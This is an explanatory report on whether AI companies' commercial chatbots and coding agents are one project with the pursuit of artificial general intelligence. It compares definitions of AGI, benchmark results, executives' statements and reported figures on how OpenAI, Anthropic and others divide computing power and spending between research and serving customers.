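# Commercial chatbots, coding tools and the pursuit of general intelligence

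## What are chatbots, coding tools and general intelligence?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several rivals build large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They sell access to these models mainly as assistants and coding agents. Assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions and do tasks in conversation. Coding agents read, write, run and test code over many steps with little supervision. Many of these companies also say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do, or quickly learn, most of the cognitive work that people do.

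People disagree about whether commercial AI products and the pursuit of general intelligence are one project or two. The Star's *What exactly are AI companies trying to build?*, a New York Times guide from September 2025, lists six separate promises behind the industry's spending. Better search and more productive office workers are near the top, and both are obviously things companies can charge for. Human-level AI comes last, and the guide notes that nobody had explained how it would make money. Whether the two are one project matters to anyone who forecasts AI, because much of what outsiders can see (releases, prices, revenue, test scores) comes from the product side.

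### One model, two products

The same model can be used in both an assistant and a coding agent. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To run an assistant, the company's software sends the model the conversation so far along with some standing instructions, and shows the customer the reply. To run a coding agent, the software also gives the model a list of tools for tasks such as opening files, changing lines and running tests. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it produces a message saying the job is finished or hits a limit. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness.

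A single model can do many kinds of work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the model's results in web browsing, software engineering, science and professional office work. When a company retrains such a model to please programmers, it also changes the model that answers a student's question about the French Revolution, for better or worse.

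### How companies make a model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the company runs the model over a very large collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average penalty on text the model has not seen. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one in four gives a penalty of 2 bits, and one in two gives 1 bit.

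Developers don't set out to teach a model history or arithmetic during pretraining, but both help it guess the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks this makes word prediction a special task that leads to an open-ended range of others. Commercial choices affect both the size of the model and the content of its training text. A larger model costs more for every answer it later gives a customer, and the company decides how much of the text is code.

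A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training is all the later work that makes the model usable, and it has two main parts.

In preference training, people, or models that imitate their judgments, compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and the company trains its model to give more answers of that kind. Commercial interests can influence this training because the company chooses the raters and the requests they see, and can make both choices to suit what its subscribers ask for.

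Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. To learn to fix a software bug, for example, the model attempts the same repair many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This costs little to repeat, but it works only for tasks where somebody can write a program to check the result. Companies choose what the model practises, and they pay for training on work they expect to sell. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build training environments (simulated tasks with automatic graders) for using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.

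Patel also notes a difference between the training stages that matters for forecasts. Pretraining loss has fallen smoothly as computing power grew by several orders of magnitude, but by the end of 2025 nobody had published a trend of comparable quality for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### What people mean by general intelligence

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition has steadily narrowed from a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car, to one that does what people do at a computer, and then to one that does most of the economically valuable computer work. Meanwhile, the required level of ability has gradually risen. Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow,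 while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching people is therefore not enough. "Most" is less clear, since one could count occupations, hours or wages. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the wording leaves quality, supervision and cost open, and objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap, and it can match people at things nobody pays for. Still, the definition puts AGI on the same scale as commercial products, so a firm that sells ever better substitutes for paid work is more or less by definition moving towards AGI.

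**The Microsoft contract.** For years Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a more concrete test than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in the clause's wording. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the year before, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

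According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate $100 billion in profit. If so, a very lucrative chatbot that did not outperform people would not have qualified, and the common retelling, "AGI means $100 billion", is incomplete.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so early (Fortune, 2025). The revised deal required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the present terms. It holds a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about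 progress that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports this as fact.

**Learning efficiency.** In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it, how much it practiced, and how much the test differs from the practice. He rejects measuring intelligence by performance at work or any other task, because developers with enough data or hand-built knowledge can reach any level of skill at a chosen task, and the result reveals little about how the system would do at a different one. A person who plays strong chess must have learned it, so their play is evidence that they can learn, but the same inference fails for a machine built to play chess.

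Chollet's formal version separates the learner from what it learns. An "intelligent system", such as a training algorithm, uses feedback from a series of situations to generate a "skill program", such as a network that plays one game. Only the skill program is tested, and it is frozen by then. If two learners start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that produces the better program is more intelligent. On this view, a finished language model looks a lot like a skill program, and much of the intelligence lies with the engineers and the training procedure behind it. The comparison is imperfect because language models also learn new tasks within a single conversation.

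Patel loosely defines general intelligence as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition excludes physical work, sets a far higher share than "most", and counts only entire jobs. In one anecdote, a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains a hundred such small judgments, which change from day to day. Automating whole jobs would therefore require something close to the ability to learn that Chollet describes, although Patel's definition doesn't include it.

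The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now dated, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative because both come from the same survey. The report also finds that even people who share a definition and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

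### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical company works through the labour market one occupation at a time. For each, it builds training environments and trains its model until the model, working unsupervised, outperforms experienced staff. After some years it has covered four fifths of all knowledge-work jobs, and those jobs earn 60% of the country's wages. The one remaining weakness is that when a new kind of accounting software comes out that a human bookkeeper could learn in an afternoon, the model can't use it until the company has built another environment and run a hundred thousand practice attempts.

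| Definition | Is the imagined system AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if "most" means more than half of wages |
| Microsoft contract, as The Decoder summarised it | Unclear: it outperforms people, but competition could keep profits below $100 billion |
| Human-level learning efficiency, after Chollet | No: it needs vastly more practice than a person |
| Patel's 95% of knowledge-work jobs | No: it covers 80% |

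Conversely, a system that could learn any trade as fast as a bright school-leaver would do well by Chollet's standard, even if it had not yet been taught one and so could not do any job.

Aguilera Briones applied a similar exercise to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance at chosen tasks. It failed under Chollet's definition and under one borrowed from human intelligence testing, where the systems had severe gaps in long-term memory. It could not be judged under the economic definition because there was too little data on replaced labour. One author selected the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement. The result under Chollet's definition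 is also dated because it relied on a low score on a benchmark from 2025.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The field relies heavily on benchmarks because testers define success beforehand, every system faces the same tasks, and the tests are easy to repeat. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. ARC-AGI-3, which grew out of a puzzle set that Chollet devised, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1% on it.

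Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, a direct comparison of how much experience a person and a machine need in an unfamiliar setting. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, but it still declined to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format.

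Others were less reserved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that month, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society points out. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a desktop computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, so these scores do not prove that Astra is worse at office work than at strange games. But its near-perfect score on the games does not show whether it meets a definition of AGI based on work.

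### Measuring breadth instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers stop evaluating models for intelligence and measure generality instead. They observe that models that do better on earlier ARC puzzles are not reliably the ones that people prefer in side-by-side votes, or the ones that do best at practical tasks such as extracting names from text. To measure generality, they would weight every task a model might face by how likely it is to come up, then compute the model's expected score.

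The proposal drops two assumptions often made about intelligence, that a fixed set of tasks can represent all others and that a single inner quality explains success across tasks. In a thought experiment, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for average performance across all three sports. The second treats handball and badminton as representative, and the robot fails at polo. The third searches for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds no single quantity that serves all three. The example shows that one can pursue breadth without the other two assumptions, but because Dhar and colleagues stipulate the outcomes, it provides little evidence about whether a common factor exists in real models.

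Averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error of an estimate by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks give an estimate roughly ten times as precise as one. This holds only if the tasks are drawn independently from the range that matters, and few benchmark collections come close to that.

Dhar and colleagues also examine how success declines as tasks get harder, because two models with equal averages may fail at quite different levels of difficulty. Their score for generality is the inverse of the spread of success over difficulty. This score is misleading without the average. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has a smaller spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, and so counts as more general.

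A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Weighting tasks by wages gives something like the definition in OpenAI's charter, while putting most of the weight on tasks that nobody has prepared for gives something closer to Chollet's. The proposal makes the disagreement explicit as a choice of weights but does not resolve it.

### Three ways for a goal to be distinct

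Given these definitions, asking whether general intelligence is a distinct goal from selling chatbots and coding tools raises several questions, which may have different answers.

The question can be about what the people who run these companies are trying to achieve. In July 2019, in a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI wrote that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus". Its leaders evidently saw two aims at that time. Founding documents, contracts and choices made under pressure bear on whether they still do.

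The question can be about what the staff and the computers do all day. People with the same aim may still do different work. For example, one team may build practice tasks for Excel while another looks for a way to make a model learn Excel in an afternoon, even if both believe that they are building AGI. The evidence here is budgets, hiring and the content of training.

The question can also be about the resulting abilities, regardless of intent. The imagined company never tried to build a fast learner, but if its model, after learning three hundred occupations, could pick up the next one in a day, product work would have produced general intelligence in Chollet's sense. If the three-hundredth occupation took as much practice as the first, the model would have many skills but be no better at learning than when it started, even if the company's founders had sincerely aimed at AGI.

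## Do AI companies see products and general intelligence as one goal or two?

Leaders of AI companies often talk about their aims, usually to potential investors, customers or employees. Their statements, and those of their critics, fall roughly into five accounts. The first is that products pay for research. The second is that the companies have become ordinary product businesses, and the third is that AGI is mostly a story that brings in money. Some researchers hold a fourth view, that products are a detour, while OpenAI's president holds a fifth, that products and AGI are one project. More than one of these can be true, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against each.

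### Products pay for the research

In the spring of 2019, a journalist asked Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, how the company would make money. Altman said nobody there had any idea. OpenAI had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Merchant (2024) tells this story in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, and traces the events around it. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders had concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a non-profit. In March 2019 they set up a company with a cap on investors' profits. That July, still wary of building a product, they chose to license early technology to Microsoft, and ChatGPT followed three years later.

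The reasoning is that AGI needs enormous computing power that donors won't pay for, so OpenAI has to sell something before AGI exists. The products need not bring AGI any closer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still described products and AGI as having been separate efforts when he spoke to Kantrowitz in April 2026 (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). One effort developed the technology, and the other deployed it, partly "to help sustain the business".

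In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says that selling access to models is a poor business after counting the cost of training, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He says companies train them anyway because a leading model puts them in a position to profit from whichever applications turn out to be valuable, such as ChatGPT or coding. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, had invested in OpenAI, so the argument suited its interests, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. A firm with no interest in AGI would have the same reason to train frontier models, so heavy spending on research is poor evidence that products are only a means to AGI.

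We can tell the two motives apart when they conflict. If products are a means to general intelligence, OpenAI should be willing to give up a profitable product line that gets in the way of research. If it moved researchers onto customers' requests year after year, with no gain for the research, that would be evidence that products are not just a means.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a reason for research that has nothing to do with revenue. He wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, and that such defence will be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company could use this reason to justify what it was already doing. But if OpenAI acts on it, defensive work should sometimes visibly come before paying customers when computing power runs short.

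### The companies have become ordinary product businesses

In the summer of 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* in AI as Normal Technology. They thought the success of ChatGPT had misled the industry. People found so many uses for it that developers confused a model that could do a task with a product that did it. In their view, OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on models and neglected products. OpenAI, for example, took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft made the opposite mistake and put AI into everything.

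By 2024 the companies were turning towards products. Narayanan and Kapoor read the boardroom fight at OpenAI, in which the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, as fundamentally a conflict over this shift. Many researchers who cared more about AGI had left for Anthropic, although Anthropic had recognised that it needed products too. Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed the change, arguing that ordinary people want tools that are easy to use, whereas bare models had appealed disproportionately to bad actors, who are more willing to work out what a new technology can do for them.

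They listed five obstacles: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. Reliability differs from capability. An AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable but too unreliable to be a useful product, and the techniques that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%. Errors also compound over a long job. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step job succeeds only about 35% of the time.

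A cheaper model can help because it can be run several times on the same task. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. Someone still has to pick out the successful attempt. Programmers can often do this by running tests, but a wrong hotel booking may go unnoticed until the traveller arrives. This helps explain why coding became an early market.

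Much of this diagnosis has held up. Brockman admits that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions while the company neglected what he calls the "last mile" of usability. The models had never seen the messy code that real companies work with. Around mid-2025, OpenAI assigned a team to find the gaps and build training environments to fill them, including some in which a person interrupts the model halfway. While developing a model, OpenAI's researchers now think about how people will use it.

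Costs have kept falling too. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the cost of the same level of capability fell more than a hundredfold in 18 months. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in an August 2026 interview that one OpenAI model had helped cut the running cost of another by about 80% (许, *OpenAI高管预判*). The only figure for reliability is Brockman's estimate that models in late 2025 went from doing 20% of a user's tasks to 80%. That is an executive's impression, and it concerns how many tasks a model can do rather than how often it gets a given task right.

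The word "pivoting" fits less well, since it implies leaving something behind. OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher in 2026. When it shut down video generation with its Sora models, it continued the research for use in robotics, which Brockman describes as still partly in the research phase. A company that cared only about sales might well have dropped both projects. This evidence is not decisive, because large firms have always paid for some research with a distant return. A funding squeeze would be a better test, because a pure product business would first close the projects that had no customers.

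Narayanan and Kapoor also expected large economic effects to take a decade or more, because organisations would have to rebuild their work around the new tools even after developers had overcome the obstacles. Two years is too short to judge that prediction. Sottiaux put Codex at about 20 million users in August 2026. That is rapid adoption, but a user count does not show how much people's work has changed. The essay's scepticism about extrapolating capabilities looks weaker after the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3.

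### General intelligence as a substitute for a business model

Merchant thinks Altman's answer of 2019 explains much of what followed. OpenAI had no business plan but an excellent story, and years of low interest rates had accustomed investors to backing companies like Uber and WeWork for their stories. Merchant's evidence is a timeline of OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI used the term "human-level AI" in its founding post in 2015. It made AGI the central term in its charter of April 2018, two months after announcing the departure of Elon Musk, its most important early donor. AGI was in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI brought up AGI again in May 2024, shortly after the actor Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. Merchant concludes that OpenAI talks about AGI most when it needs money or wants to remind the press what is at stake. Talking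 about AGI also helps sales, because managers who hope to save on labour like the idea of a machine that can do anything a person can.

Merchant chose the entries in this timeline. OpenAI was also raising money, restructuring or dealing with a scandal for most of the period, so almost any mention of AGI would fall near one of those events. A fairer test would count uses of "AGI" in everything OpenAI published and compare the months around funding rounds with the quiet ones.

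Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, the biggest deal on the timeline, is an awkward case because OpenAI's statement about it did not mention AGI. Merchant notes that ChatGPT was still rising rapidly at the time, and that the term returned two months later, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4. That explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because it accounts for both the use of the term and its absence.

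Merchant also argues that by 2024 AGI had become purely a marketing term, unconnected to research. One of Merchant's examples is MavenAGI, a customer-support company whose launch OpenAI publicised. But OpenAI didn't choose the name, so it shows little about what OpenAI's researchers were trying to build.

Merchant accepts that Altman was sincere and thinks it doesn't matter whether the people involved believe what they say. An idealist who needs billions of dollars has good reason to mention AGI to investors, so Merchant's account is compatible with the view that products fund research. But it also implies that the promise of AGI should matter less once a company has a working business. By mid-2024 OpenAI had annualised revenue of $3.4 billion, and the consulting firm PwC had bought 101,000 seats. OpenAI's leaders still talked about AGI just as readily in 2026. This counts somewhat against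 Merchant, though a company that buys so much computing power may continue to need investors whatever it sells.

A change of vocabulary fits Merchant's account better. On 6 September 2026 Willison noticed that two new pieces from OpenAI were both about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and commented, "I think it's their new AGI". One of them, however, included data on how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents in their daily work, which is much more concrete than a promise to ask a future machine for business advice.

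Some of the excitement would exist without any marketing. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation with Patel (2026), John Schulman describes a recurring cycle. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, led the preference training behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. He says a new model astonishes people and they call it AGI, but after a month or so of use "it starts to feel dumb".

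### Products as a detour

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. In June 2024, Sutskever announced a new company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). They called it Safe Superintelligence (SSI), after the AI they meant to build, which would be well beyond human ability. On its website, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company promises "one goal and one product".

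One argument for such a laboratory is that it avoids commercial pressure. A firm with customers has to keep updating its products and defending its place on the leaderboards, and SSI wanted to grow without doing either. Sutskever gave a second, scientific argument in a November 2025 interview, summarised in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In his view, AI went through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. More data and computing power will still bring gains, but are unlikely to bring leaps like those of the past decade, because current models generalise far worse than people do. If the missing piece is an idea, more revenue from the existing method won't supply it, and staff who spend their days on customers' problems are unlikely to find it. Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn gives this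 worry a theoretical basis, since customers pay for skill.

The historical evidence is mixed. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, took part in the same conversation as Schulman. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill traced the GPT models to a leap of intuition by the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, who turned to predicting text when DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018, when it had nothing to sell. But the transformer, the network design GPT relies on, came from Google, one of the world's largest product companies. Researchers at both organizations had computers, time and funding from others.

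SSI had no revenue, product or published research as of late August 2026, so there is little to judge it by. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its total funding at $7 billion. In July 2026 it gained access to a new generation of Nvidia hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and Sutskever said it had research worth scaling up.

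There were rumours of a first model from SSI. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote that he had access to the most important release of the year, but he did not name the developer. Even if he meant SSI, his claim is weak evidence because a16z is an investor in the company. SSI so far fits Merchant's thesis better than OpenAI ever did, because its investors have paid for the promise alone.

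Sutskever has said that SSI might release a product early if superintelligence turns out to be far off, or to let the world get used to the technology, so a release would not refute him. The argument that products are a detour would suffer more if a product company closed the gap in generalisation first. OpenAI, which makes its money from chatbots and coding tools, has gone some way towards that. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is a narrow result, but the games require the kind of ability that commercial training was supposed to neglect.

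Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described the opposite possibility to Patel. AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, yet still face a persistent gap between simulation and real work. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. Despite the disappointment after each release, Schulman expects AI to surpass the best human experts at every kind of cognitive work done on a computer within three or four years.

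### One project

Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". He says one model, with slight adjustments, can handle speech, images, code and office work. Codex began as a tool for programmers, but OpenAI came to think that its underlying technology was mostly about solving problems, which is as useful for a spreadsheet as for a program. He also says that to develop its models further, OpenAI now needs to see them at work in the real world. If he is right about all of this, improving the product and approaching AGI are the same activity.

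OpenAI has been merging its products. In April 2026 it was planning a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser. By August, Sottiaux said, Codex had already become part of ChatGPT, and both names should eventually be replaced by a single "personal AGI". Programmers would see a development environment in it, salespeople would see email and customer data, and most people would see a plain chat window.

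Sottiaux used to work at Google's DeepMind, which had a chatbot prototype about a year before ChatGPT came out. He says DeepMind wasn't designed to release consumer products, whereas OpenAI's research and product teams work out ideas together.

"Personal AGI" means less than AGI does in OpenAI's charter. Brockman describes an assistant that knows its user well, shares the user's goals and can be trusted. Even an excellent assistant might not meet the charter's definition, so OpenAI could launch a personal AGI without having built AGI. Brockman's own definition of AGI is closer to the charter's. He requires a system that can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In April, five months before he said that AGI had arrived, he estimated that OpenAI was "70-80%" of the way there and admitted that this was more a feeling than science.

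The novelist Robin Sloan goes further and argues that AGI has already arrived. In a January 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Sloan says that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, while language models turned out to be general. If Sloan is right, the products are already general intelligence and there is no second goal. This argument takes "general" to mean only breadth and leaves open how well the system has to perform, which is where Brockman and Sutskever disagree.

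Brockman's reasons don't fully support his conclusion. He cites a physics problem that a model solved in 12 hours, and a website that used to take him about four hours of prompting but by December 2025 took a single request. These examples show that the models were improving quickly, but not that the same method will remove the weaknesses he concedes. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes" and said you have to make a bet. His better argument is that OpenAI doesn't have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, so maintaining two very different kinds of model is hard. That is a good reason to combine the work whether or not AGI is possible.

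His story about programming contests is also evidence that the two goals don't fully overlap. If general ability and usefulness were the same thing, the model that won the contests should also have been the best at customers' code, but making it so took a separate effort. In McGrew's experience, better reasoning carries over to many fields, so training on mathematics improves a model's legal reasoning, while an appealing personality takes long and specific effort by people with a feel for human nature. Only the reasoning work would then clearly serve both goals. Schulman would probably divide the work differently. He thinks deciding what people want from a model is the last job humans will keep, which makes it part of building AGI as well as a service to subscribers.

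Brockman's claim that there is one project would be hard to defend if assistants and coding agents kept improving for customers without getting better at unfamiliar tasks that no product is sold for. It would also be weaker if OpenAI had to build a separate kind of model for something that general intelligence requires. Robotics may already be such a case, since Brockman places the Sora models on a different technical branch from the GPT series. His claim is therefore most plausible for work done at a computer.

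## Which work gets the computing power and the staff?

Brockman's best argument for combining OpenAI's work was that the company is short of chips. In a shortage, researchers can't use chips that are serving customers, so a company's leaders have to decide whether to put customers or research first. Budgets are therefore better evidence of their priorities than public statements, although some spending helps both.

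### What the chips do

Most of the work of serving customers is running a finished model, which engineers call "inference". The other big uses of chips are training the next model and running experiments, in which researchers test ideas at a smaller scale before committing to a full training run.

Companies also run models for their own purposes, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning and powering coding agents for their staff. Larsen and Dean (2026) call this internal inference in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for audited disclosure of computing budgets. They separately count idle chips and the classifiers that detect misuse. They also single out customer traffic that a company later trains on, because serving it both earns money and improves the next model.

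The training run that produces a released model is a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. This estimate comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Final runs took about 12% of the spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

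Research and development is not necessarily aimed at general intelligence. Denain and Wu estimate, with wide uncertainty, that MiniMax used about 40% of its training computing power in 2025 on Hailuo, a video generator. Hailuo also brought in about a third of the company's revenue, and they say companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define work that makes AI more capable so that it could be limited. They would exempt narrow product development, but they think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work exactly and would rather count too much as capability work than too little.

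### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computing power

In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic argued that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

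Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and AI-driven research and development used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Both figures are shares of research computing, so neither measures how much computing went to customers. The 12% is also hard to interpret because EconoTimes doesn't explain whether "AI-driven" covers only running AI agents or also the experiments they start.

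Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its filing to sell shares on the stock market. Most of that went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For 2025, Epoch AI had used press reports to put the customers' share at about 40%, so the share seems to have fallen while sales were growing very fast. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI worked out the 2025 serving cost from a reported profit margin and calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

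The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), is that OpenAI gave research the larger share of its computing power in 2024 but divided it about evenly between research and customers in 2025.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of $16.3 billion | About half of $16.3 billion |
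| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third of $8.9 billion |

The OpenAI amounts come from reported spending that Epoch AI collected (Epoch AI for serving in 2024; *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026, for the 2025 total). They imply that research spending grew from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, while its share of the computing bill fell from roughly three quarters to half.

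Computing capacity is growing so fast that a project's share of it is a poor guide to how much research a company can do. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a project whose share halved in that time would still have about eight times as much computing power as before. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

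Both companies devote at least as much computing power to future models as to current customers, which counts against the view that they have become ordinary product businesses. But, as McGrew's argument implies, these budgets can't show what the research is for.

### What the companies spend on people

Much less information is available about staff than about computing. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025 and about $2.9 billion on everything else, including wages. The Chinese companies' accounts list staff spending separately. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $180 million on computing over three quarters, while Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $192 million on computing in half a year.

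OpenAI spent roughly $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and just under $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If research computing cost about $8 billion, some $11 billion would be left for researchers' pay, data and other research costs, though this estimate is rough because it combines two sets of figures. Software companies usually count the pay of engineers who build their apps as research and development, so the $19 billion probably includes a good deal of product work.

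None of this gives separate headcounts for research and products. Changes in staff responsibilities are more informative, and OpenAI made several in 2026.

### OpenAI changes course

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, calling it a critical time for ChatGPT. OpenAI would delay advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google's models were putting pressure on OpenAI and that many businesses preferred Anthropic's coding tools. Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said a big part of the effort was to improve the models faster in chosen areas. The code red thus put ChatGPT and the research behind it ahead of quick revenue from advertising.

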